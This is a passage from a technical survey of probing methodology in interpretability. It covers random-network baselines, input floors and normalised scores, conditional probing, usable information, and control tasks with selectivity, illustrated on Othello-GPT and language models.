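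### Several meanings of "random"

Researchers can compare a trained network with a random one in at least five ways. Zhang and Bowman randomised the whole network, while Wieting and Kiela put random encoders on top of trained word vectors. Both teams called their networks random, but their baselines test different things.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture and the rule for drawing initial weights | Every weight |
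| Step-0 checkpoint | The exact weights from which this network started | Everything training did |
| Resampled weights | Mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Every individual weight |
| Shuffled weights | The exact set of values in each trained matrix | Their arrangement |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The learned vector for each token | Every layer that processes the vectors |

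A fresh initialisation shows what a probe can typically read from an untrained network of this kind. The step-0 checkpoint, a copy saved before the first training step, isolates the effect of one training run. Training usually changes the size of the weights, and neither baseline accounts for this. Resampling and shuffling do, and shuffling also preserves any unusually large values. Size matters for the mechanism described above because larger random weights make the attention scores less equal. A head may then attend mostly to a few earlier moves, which would make the rest harder to recover with a probe.

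Keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the learned token vectors already explain the result. For Othello, these vectors might show which squares are close to each other on the board, but the vectors alone can't show a disc's colour because a move has the same vector in every game.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several of these baselines on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used step-0 checkpoints and models with resampled weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. They trained sparse autoencoders rather than fitting probes to chosen labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit, or latent, corresponds to a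 meaningful concept.

A language model wrote an explanation of when each latent was active, and a model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in new examples activated that latent. The resulting scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Good scores therefore required a consistent vector for each token, which random embeddings also provide, but did not require trained weights.

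Latents in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The explanation for one latent from a step-0 model mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, but in its top examples the latent was active only on the word "trainers". An average score doesn't show whether a latent detects one word or a more abstract concept, just as average accuracy over a board doesn't separate accuracy on emptiness from accuracy on colour.

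Heap and colleagues are cautious about applying their result to games. They cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. One reason they give is that words for particular concepts are rare in text, so a detector for a single word often looks meaningful, but useful concepts on a game board need not be rare.

### The need for several random networks

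A random network's score varies with the draw of its weights. Zhang and Bowman report two initialisations separately. The two networks' accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points in any layer with all the probe data, but their supertag scores differ by 1.1 points in both recurrent layers with 1% of the data. Wieting and Kiela averaged over five seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws), and the standard deviation was mostly below 0.6 points but reached 1.1 for the random LSTM on one task. The average difference they found between SkipThought and the random encoders, 0.4 points, is too small to rank the two confidently.

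The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap being tested. Variation of about one point would not change the conclusion for nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT, but it would obscure the difference of 0.005 for drug-likeness in SynFlowNet. If the scores of $n$ random networks have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many networks halves the standard error.

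The seeds also need to change the network's weights, not just the probe. A step-0 checkpoint gives only one draw of random weights unless the researchers trained the model several times, which would also show how much trained networks differ from one another. Heap and colleagues ran five seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so the uncertainty is least clear for the larger models, where the trained and random scores were closest.

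## How much of the board can be predicted from the moves without any network?

Nanda and colleagues guessed the state of each square from the square and the move number alone, and were right 61.8% of the time. This is a simple example of an input floor, the accuracy reached from a declared set of simple input features without a network. A probe that scores 62% on Othello-GPT gives no reason to think that the network represents the board, because the guess does about as well.

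The guess works for both absolute labels, such as "black", and relative labels, such as "mine" or "yours". Black makes the odd-numbered moves unless someone has had to pass, so we can nearly always tell whose turn it is from the move number and convert one kind of label to the other. A baseline that used a richer summary of the moves would be more accurate, so a probe that beats one baseline may not beat another.

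### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In a preprint of October 2026, Garg turned this idea into a scale for probe scores. To use it, researchers choose a target $T$ (here the state of one square), the full information $I$ that the network receives (the list of moves), and some restricted information $O$, a simple summary of the input. For a numerical target, the floor and the ceiling are the largest shares of the target's variance that anyone could predict from $O$ and from $I$:

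$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variation in the target that remains once $O$ is known. The gap $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$ is the headroom. For targets with a few fixed labels, such as Othello squares, Garg uses accuracy instead of shares of variance. The normalised score is then

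$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe with $U = 0$ is only as accurate as a prediction from the simple features, and one with $U = 1$ is as accurate as the input allows. $U$ is negative when the probe is less accurate than the simple features.

No probe can predict the board more accurately than the best method that uses only the moves, because the network computes its activations from the moves. In Othello that method is 100% accurate, since a program can replay the moves and label every square correctly. The move list leaves out passes, but the program can infer them because the rules determine when a player has to pass.

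With a ceiling of 1, a probe with accuracy $a$ and a floor of $f$ give

$$U = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-f}$$

$U$ makes the same correction as Probe Skill but uses a better-informed guess as the reference. It compares error rates, so a value of 0.45 means the probe makes 45% fewer errors than the simple features do.

### Three sets of move features

Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 games of random legal moves and drew eight positions from each, giving 512,000 squares to label. Garg used 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for selecting a method and 20% for the final test. To find each floor, Garg fitted several kinds of predictor to the features, including a linear one, a small neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no rules. The predictor that did best on the selection games set the floor.

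There are three feature sets, and each adds to the one before:

- Position: the move number and the location of the square.
- Recency: whether one of the last four moves filled the square, who made that move, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- Placement: whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago.

| Features | Floor, absolute | Floor, relative | Occupied squares only, absolute | Linear predictor, absolute | Linear predictor, relative |
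|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Placement | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The position floor matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by simple counting on different games, which is a useful check on both figures. On occupied squares, the position predictor does worse than guessing at random between black and white, because it isn't given which squares are filled and labels many of them "empty".

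The placement features remove that problem and describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. They identify all the empty squares, about 46% of the total, and the predictor gets 64% of the disc colours right. The overall accuracy is therefore $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.64 \approx 0.81$, which matches the reported floor to within rounding. Guessing the colours at random would give 0.73, so the history of each square, mainly who played there, adds seven or eight percentage points. The remaining 19 to 20 points, or 12 to 13 squares per board, are due to flips.

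The linear predictor with placement features does worse on absolute labels than on relative ones. The features record whether the player to move or the opponent placed each disc, so this is probably the same difficulty that linear probes have with absolute labels.

### Three probes on the scale

Garg then fitted a separate probe for every square to Othello-GPT's activations and compared the results with each floor.

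| Probe | Accuracy | $U$ above position | $U$ above recency | $U$ above placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, absolute | 0.745 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, absolute | 0.892 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Linear, relative | 0.986 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The linear probe with absolute labels gets about 16 squares per board wrong, while the placement features get between 12 and 13 wrong. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that a linear probe can read the effect of flips in terms of black and white. The network may still contain this information, since the nonlinear probe reads much more from it.

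The exact value of −0.30 is less reliable than the conclusion, because it compares a linear probe with decision trees. When Garg used linear predictors for both, the floor dropped to 0.762 and $U$ rose to −0.07. That floor is probably too low because of how the features record the player. Li and colleagues' best linear probe, at 79.6%, almost matches the higher floor. On any of these figures, a linear probe with absolute labels shows little or nothing beyond who placed which disc.

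The nonlinear probe's $U$ of 0.45 is the least reliable of the three results. Each probe learned from about 4,700 positions, whereas the floor's predictor was fitted to all 64 squares together and so had roughly 64 times as many examples. Li and colleagues reached 98.3% with a nonlinear probe on the same network, which would give a $U$ of about 0.91 against a floor of 0.80. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different positions, but it suggests that Garg's probe missed about half of the headroom more because of the small sample than because of Othello-GPT. Garg therefore describes the probe accuracies, and the resulting values of $U$, as lower bounds.

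The shortage of data hardly matters for the linear probe with relative labels. The probe gets about one square per board wrong, compared with 12 for the placement features. With far more training data, Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.6%, which would raise $U$ from 0.92 to about 0.98. These results are strong evidence that Othello-GPT's activations reflect flips in a form that can be extracted with a single matrix.

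Recomputing these values from the rounded accuracies gives slightly different answers. For the two probes with absolute labels, a floor of 0.80 gives −0.275 and 0.46 instead of the published −0.30 and 0.45, which imply an unrounded floor of about 0.804. For relative labels, a floor of 0.81 gives 0.93 instead of the published 0.92, which implies a floor of about 0.814. An error in the floor matters more for less accurate probes. Raising the floor from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers $U$ by 0.07 for the linear absolute probe and 0.03 for the nonlinear one, but by less than 0.01 for the relative probe.

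### What counts as a simple feature?

The linear probe with absolute labels recovers a third of the headroom above the position floor, so it does better than a prediction from the square and the move number alone. It recovers none of the headroom above the placement floor, so it does no better than a record of who played on each square.

The floor depends on the predictor being given these features for only one square at a time. If it were given the placement features of all 64 squares, the whole list of moves could be reconstructed from the number of moves since each disc was placed. In principle the floor would then equal the ceiling, although a weak predictor would still fall short of it. An input floor therefore depends on which features are used, how much of the input the predictor is given, and how capable the predictor is.

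Many rules of thumb fall between placement and a full simulation. For instance, a disc next to the latest move has often just flipped if the player who moved also has a disc on its far side. Garg acknowledges that features which approximate flips this way would raise the floor and lower $U$. A floor of 0.85 would lower $U$ for the nonlinear probe with absolute labels from 0.45 to 0.28. The result with relative labels is much less sensitive to the floor. Its $U$ would still be 0.86 with a floor of 0.90, and would drop below one half only if the floor exceeded 0.97.

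The floor should include such rules if researchers want to know whether the network does more than combine rules of thumb. It should leave them out if researchers want to know whether the activations reflect flips at all, because using the rules is already a way of estimating flips. Garg recommends stating the target and both kinds of information before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several nested floors where no single choice is obvious. Otherwise a researcher could pick whichever floor gives the most striking result.

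The preprint is recent, and its only author, an independent researcher, reports that coding agents helped with the analysis code and that the outputs were checked. Several of its numbers agree with earlier work, including the position floor and the accuracy of the linear probe with absolute labels, which Nanda and colleagues put at 75.0%. The main conclusions depend on the placement floor, which has no counterpart in Nanda and colleagues' paper.

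### When there is no headroom

Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose the target depends on $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$, and that $X$ is the evidence about $Z$ that the full input adds to $O$. Garg proves two upper limits on the headroom $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\,\mathrm{MI}(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

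$L(O)$ is the fastest rate at which the target changes with $Z$, and $M$ is the most it can change in total. MI (mutual information) measures how much $X$ reveals about $Z$ once $O$ is known.

If the target barely depends on $Z$, the left-hand limit is close to zero and the floor is close to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The version of Othello in which enclosed discs keep their colour is an extreme case. In that version, placement alone determines the whole board, so even a perfect probe score could not show that a network had computed anything more.

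If the input contains little information about $Z$, the right-hand limit is close to zero and the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg calls this weak identification. It cannot happen in Othello if the network receives every move. It could happen if the network received only the last ten moves, because the flips would still determine the board but the input would no longer determine the flips. A low probe score would then reflect the missing moves rather than a poor representation.

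Garg varied the two causes separately in simulated gene-expression data. Headroom stayed large only when the target depended strongly on the hidden variable and the input revealed that variable well. In real data the two causes often change together, so a single drop in a probe's score doesn't show which one caused it.

### The same test on language models

Garg applied the test to three kinds of claim about language models. The floors came from counts of n-grams, which are short runs of characters or words in the text. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate how well the text plus knowledge of the world would predict the target. The resulting values of $U$ are approximate, because a ceiling that is too high makes a positive $U$ too low, and a weak predictor for the floor makes $U$ too high.

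Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explains 61% of the variance in the coordinates, while the probes on the two model sizes explain 88% and 91%. The probes close at least 70% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, which is good evidence of geographical information beyond the names. For places in New York City, spelling explains 33% (95% confidence interval 29% to 37%), and the probes explain 22% and 36%. The names often contain boroughs or street numbers, so these scores can't establish that the model has a map of the city.

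The evidence that a model represents truth depends on how researchers test the probe. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. In datasets that compare two numbers, a predictor that uses only the wording is 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe can barely do better. But when that predictor is trained on those datasets and tested on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy falls to 49%. The published probes reach 97% on the same test, which wording learned from the number comparisons can't explain.

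Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies from 94% to 98%. A classifier that sees only the wording reaches 92% to 98%. The text contains clues to these attributes by design, because language models wrote the conversations while playing users who had them. With this floor so close to 100%, a difference of only a point or two between the probe and the floor changes $U$ a lot, and $U$ is 0.27 for gender but −0.24 for education. Garg therefore compares the raw accuracies here and concludes that they neither establish nor rule out a model of the user.

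### What does a representation add to the baseline?

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can mislead when the two succeed on different examples. For example, a hypothetical layer of Othello-GPT might store only the current colour of each disc that no longer shows its placer's colour. If a third of all discs were like this, a probe that read their colours and predicted "empty" for every other square would be right on about 64% of squares. It would score far below the placement floor, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the placement features lack. A linear probe given both the layer and the placement features could reconstruct the entire board by giving the stored colour more weight than the placement.

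This is the problem that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, set out to solve. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the representation $H$, and another on the baseline together with a block of zeros of the same size:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; H]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Perf is the probe's performance on test data. The score does not depend on whether the representation contains information that the baseline already supplies.

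Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, using each word's context-free vector as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information for ELMo's two main layers, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent drop between the layers therefore came from information about the word itself, which the baseline already contained. In RoBERTa's later layers, part-of-speech information declined only where it was available from the word alone. Conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for named entities such as people and places.

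Garg repeated the Othello analysis this way, using linear probes throughout and the placement features as the baseline. Adding the activations changed accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 with absolute labels and from 0.808 to 0.989 with relative labels. A linear probe can therefore use the activations to gain about 18 percentage points over placement alone, but only with relative labels. Conditional probing and $U$ lead to the same conclusion here, which suggests that the negative $U$ for absolute labels did not come from the kind of mismatch in the imagined layer.

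Conditional probing compares a probe's accuracy with a baseline, but not with the highest accuracy the input allows. This makes little difference in Othello, where the moves fully determine the board and the highest possible accuracy is always 1. It matters more when the input varies in how much it reveals. In Garg's simulated meta-analysis, the conditional gain halved mainly because the gap between the baseline and the highest possible accuracy had halved.

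### Usable information

In standard information theory, a network's activations can't contain more information about the board than the moves from which the network computed them. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on an input can increase the information it carries about a target. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to the language model BERT and concluded that its representations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does.

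Pimentel and colleagues argued that probing should estimate the total information in a representation, which requires the most accurate probe available, however complex. They compared BERT with a baseline that uses only the word itself, and called the difference the gain. For parts of speech, BERT beat the baseline in only five of eleven languages, because most words are not very ambiguous. Their baseline has the same purpose as an input floor, but their advice on probes doesn't apply to Othello, where total information cannot distinguish a useful representation from a plain list of moves.

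Usable information draws that distinction by limiting what the observer can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain it with an encrypted message. The message contains everything the original text did, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it. Decrypting it adds no information in the standard sense, yet makes a great deal of information usable. Their definition starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measures how uncertain the best of them remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$:

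$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer, and $\varnothing$ means it sees no input. Usable information is how much seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, it equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also show that with linear predictors and a suitable way of scoring errors, usable information equals $R^2$ times the target's variance, so an ordinary regression probe measures a form of it.

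A network cannot add information to its input, but it can make more of that information usable to a probe. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to learned word vectors, which are easier to learn from than n-grams of the same text. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can read few of the flips from the list of moves but nearly all of them from the network's activations.

The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ also explains why different probes can give such different results on the same network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a target in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of total information about it but little usable information. Disc colours labelled as black or white are an example when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about the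 form in which a network stores something, and researchers should justify that hypothesis on grounds other than the probe's score.

### Input floors and untrained networks

Input floors and untrained-network baselines guard against different mistakes. An untrained-network baseline accounts for whatever the probe can extract from a random mixture of the moves, without anyone having to choose the relevant features in advance. But it doesn't show what training added. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 73.3% accuracy on the untrained network and 76.4% on the one trained on championship games. The improvement is real, but both scores are below the placement floor of 80%, so training may only have made it easier for the probe to read who placed each disc.

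A floor identifies the information that could explain a probe's score. Anyone can compute it for a published result without access to the model, if the inputs, labels and data splits are available. It cannot show that training was responsible for accuracy above the floor. In Zhang and Bowman's language experiments, an untrained network also beat the floor set by each word's most frequent label when there was enough probe data.

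In Othello, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe with absolute labels reached 98.3% accuracy on the trained network, above both the 74.6% for their untrained network and the placement floor of about 80%. For linear probes with relative labels, Garg gives the floor but no result for an untrained network, so that comparison has to come from the experiments by Brodjian and colleagues.

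## What do control tasks and selectivity measure, and do they suit board states?

Input floors and untrained networks do not show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. A probe with many hidden units and many training examples might learn the labels itself and use the activations only to recognise the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by training the same probe on a second task with random labels, which the network cannot have learned.

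### Random labels for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for every word type, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary. The word then has that tag wherever it occurs. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the labels of a sentence are

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

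Grammar doesn't help predict the control labels, so the probe can only identify the word from its activation and output the tag it learned for that word in training. This also works on new sentences because a word's tag never changes. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags at the frequencies of the real tags, so guessing the most common tag works about equally well on both tasks.

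Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives both for probes on the first layer of ELMo, in per cent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
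| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Because the nonlinear probe can memorise so much more, its small lead on the real task is no evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal, since it gets 71% of the random tags right.

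### What made probes more selective

Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than to memorise random ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked if the penalty was the right size. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably make nonlinear probes more selective. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for part-of-speech tagging.

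Hewitt and Liang repeated the experiment with a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always has the same answer, which is either the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Training on fewer sentences did not solve the problem here because it also greatly lowered accuracy on the real task. Even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probe was nonlinear, so the most selective probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

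In part-of-speech tagging, the nonlinear probe often labelled names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and used its extra capacity to combine them. A nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT may similarly compute "black" from "mine" and "black to move". In that case the combination gives the right answer, but the network need not have computed it.

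### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Earlier researchers had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity is higher for the second layer. The table also includes an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Each control accuracy is the published accuracy minus selectivity.

| Representation | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | Nonlinear, real | Nonlinear, control | Nonlinear, selectivity |
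|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer score well partly because they can easily decode the word's identity. With the linear probe, selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2 than on layer 1, because control accuracy falls by 6.0 points while real accuracy falls by only 0.6. Selectivity can therefore rise because a layer loses information about the word, even if it represents grammar no better. The loss still matters for interpreting the score, because a probe that can't easily identify the word is less likely to have memorised its tag.

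Selectivity helps most in the comparison with the untrained network. The nonlinear probe for parts of speech scores 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on layer 2, but its control accuracy is 7.3 points higher on the untrained network, so memorised words probably account for more of the score there. The similar scores therefore don't show that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective than layer 1 for every probe and both tasks, but their results contain one exception, the simplest probe for grammatical dependencies, which has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

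### Board states have no word types

This kind of control needs units that recur with the same label in training and testing, as words do. A square's colour depends on the whole list of moves so far, and the same list hardly ever recurs. Othello has about 25 million legal ten-move sequences, more than the 20 million games in Othello-GPT's synthetic training set. If every sequence had its own random board, a probe fitted on a few million games could memorise boards for roughly the first nine moves and would have to guess for the other fifty. Control accuracy would stay near the base rate however large the probe was.

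A control task that treats each move as a word type and assigns a random board to each of the 60 tokens would be too easy. The residual stream contains the vector of the latest move, and a linear probe can fit any labels to 60 linearly independent vectors. The probe would probably score close to 100% on this control task for both trained and untrained networks. The best linear probe on the real board, at 99.6%, would then have a selectivity of about zero, which would only mean that the latest move can be identified from the activations.

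### Control designs of 2026

Researchers who probe for running states have recently adapted the idea in other ways. In *Refit the Probe*, which is mainly a study of interventions, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on three tasks. In parity, the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In bracket depth, it is the number of brackets still open, up to ten. In the permutation task, it is which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations.

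As a control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. The shuffled labels keep the same frequencies at every position and still change over time as real labels do. Jiang used ten shuffles across three trained copies of each network. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the probe on real labels, the probe on shuffled labels, and a guess based on position alone.

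| Task | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Guess by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.97 to 100 | 49.8 to 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 24.2 to 24.3 | 24.2 |
| Permutations | 93.8 or more | 17.5 to 17.9 | 17.7 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing in any layer. A layer's selectivity is therefore its accuracy on the real labels minus a constant, so selectivity and accuracy rank the layers in the same order.

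In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied the activation at one token of a language model's written reasoning into a run where the model answers without reasoning, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe could do well just by detecting the token's position in the reasoning.

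They used two controls. The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by reading the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between label and question. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over 25 reasoning tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and chance is 0.5.

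| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a small part of the probes' success. The weakest result is on a task about causal judgements, where the probe on Qwen scored 0.524, below its origin control and only 0.042 above the within-position control. Averaging selectivity across tasks would hide this failure, so it helps that the paper reports results for each task.

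In Othello, the origin control would assign a random board to each move number. A probe would probably learn this too easily, because Othello-GPT adds a vector for the move number directly to its input. The within-position control would swap boards between games at the same move number. On new games, a probe could then do no better than guessing the most common state of each square at each move number, which Nanda and colleagues found to be right 61.8% of the time. Shuffling whole games would have the same limit.

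### Untrained networks look selective too

A large gap between accuracy on real and shuffled labels doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the state, because shuffled labels reduce any probe to the base rate, including a probe on a network with random weights. The table calculates selectivity for the best accuracies in the original Othello-GPT paper, using 61.8% as the expected control accuracy. Nobody has published these selectivities, and a linear probe might score slightly below 61.8% on the control.

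| Network and probe | Real accuracy | Expected control | Expected selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear | 73.3 | 61.8 | 11.5 |
| Untrained, nonlinear | 74.6 | 61.8 | 12.8 |
| Trained on synthetic games, linear | 79.6 | 61.8 | 17.8 |
| Trained on synthetic games, nonlinear | 98.3 | 61.8 | 36.5 |

Even the untrained network has a selectivity of 11 to 13 points, so shuffled labels can't replace an untrained network as a baseline. Training raises the nonlinear probe's accuracy and selectivity by the same 23.7 points, because the same control accuracy is subtracted for both networks.

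Published results from *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) show the same effect. The study tested whether a probe can tell from a model's representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. When the answers were randomly permuted, accuracy was between 49% and 52% for all six models. Selectivity was therefore close to accuracy on the real answers minus 50 points, and the only change from ranking the models by selectivity instead of accuracy was that Word2Vec moved ahead of BERT.

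For numerical targets, Liétard and colleagues calculated the score as 1 minus the ratio of the error on the real task to the error on the permuted control task. A model can therefore score higher by doing worse on the control. GPT-2 had the largest real error of the six models when a linear probe predicted countries' populations, but it had the best score because its control error was unusually high. Reporting both errors alongside the score would make such cases easy to spot.

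Shuffling is also a limited test of the probe's capacity. A large enough probe could memorise the shuffled boards of all its training games, but this would raise its accuracy only on those games. Its accuracy on the test games would stay at the base rate. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because the same words recur in the test sentences.

On test data, shuffled labels are better at detecting leakage. The original Othello-GPT experiments could put positions from the same game in both the training and test data. If each game were labelled with another game's whole sequence of boards, a probe could memorise those boards from the training positions and use them to label nearby test positions. Control accuracy would then rise above 61.8%, revealing the leakage. Shuffling boards separately at each position in the game would not detect it, because neighbouring positions would get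 boards from unrelated games.

### Changing what the network learns

Jiang also ran an experiment that does isolate the effect of training, using sequences with two types of bracket. One group of networks learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned only how many brackets were open. Jiang then probed both groups for the type of the innermost open bracket, right after a closing bracket had exposed one opened at least eight tokens earlier.

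A predictor that only counts tokens gets 75.5% of these cases right, so Jiang built a stricter test set. It contains matched cases with the same counts and last four tokens but different answers, so predictors based on those features score exactly 50%. In the third of four layers, a linear probe scored 96.1% on transformers trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% on those trained to predict depth. The inputs, architecture and kind of probe were the same, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned to predict.

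Matched cases could also work for Othello. A program could search for pairs of positions in which each square was filled by the same player in both games, but a different order of moves left one square a different colour. A probe could then identify that square's colour correctly in both positions only if the activations carried information about the order of play, because the record of who played where would be identical. This wouldn't require subtracting a baseline afterwards, although suitable pairs might be rare and unlike ordinary games.

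### A control with invented flip rules

A control for board states should be as hard as the real task and let a capable probe succeed on new games. One could keep the same lists of moves but compute the labels under invented flip rules. This design is an illustration, not a published experiment.

On an imaginary board, the four centre squares stay where they are and the other 60 are randomly rearranged. Each disc is still played on its original square and in its original colour, but a program works out the flips from the lines on the imaginary board. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the player's discs on that board. If a move encloses nothing there, it flips nothing.

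Suppose the rearrangement puts F4 where C5 normally is, and F5 and D6 in the corners A1 and H8. In the game F4, F5, D6, black's first move flips D5 instead of E4 on the invented board, and the next two moves flip nothing. After three moves, the real and invented boards differ only on E4, which is black on the real board and white on the invented one.

Computing the invented board would not help Othello-GPT predict moves, but the list of moves fully determines that board. A probe that can work out flips from a record of the moves should therefore do well on both boards, even on an untrained network. If the probe does well only on the real board, and only on the trained network, the network probably computed the real board itself.

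Raw selectivity would be misleading here. In the example, the two boards agree on 63 of 64 squares, so a probe that reads the real board would get nearly everything right on the invented one. The boards should differ more later in the game, but they will always share the empty squares and many discs that never flip. Researchers would need a separate placement floor for each board and should compare how much of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy the probe closes. The gap would probably be smaller for the invented board, because real moves always flip something on the real board but often flip nothing on the invented one. Repeating the test with several random rearrangements would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

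| Control | What determines the label | How a probe can succeed on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random label per word type | The current word | Recognise the word and recall its label |
| Random label per position | The place in the sequence | Recognise the place and recall its label |
| Labels shuffled across whole sequences | Another sequence | Only by using the label frequencies |
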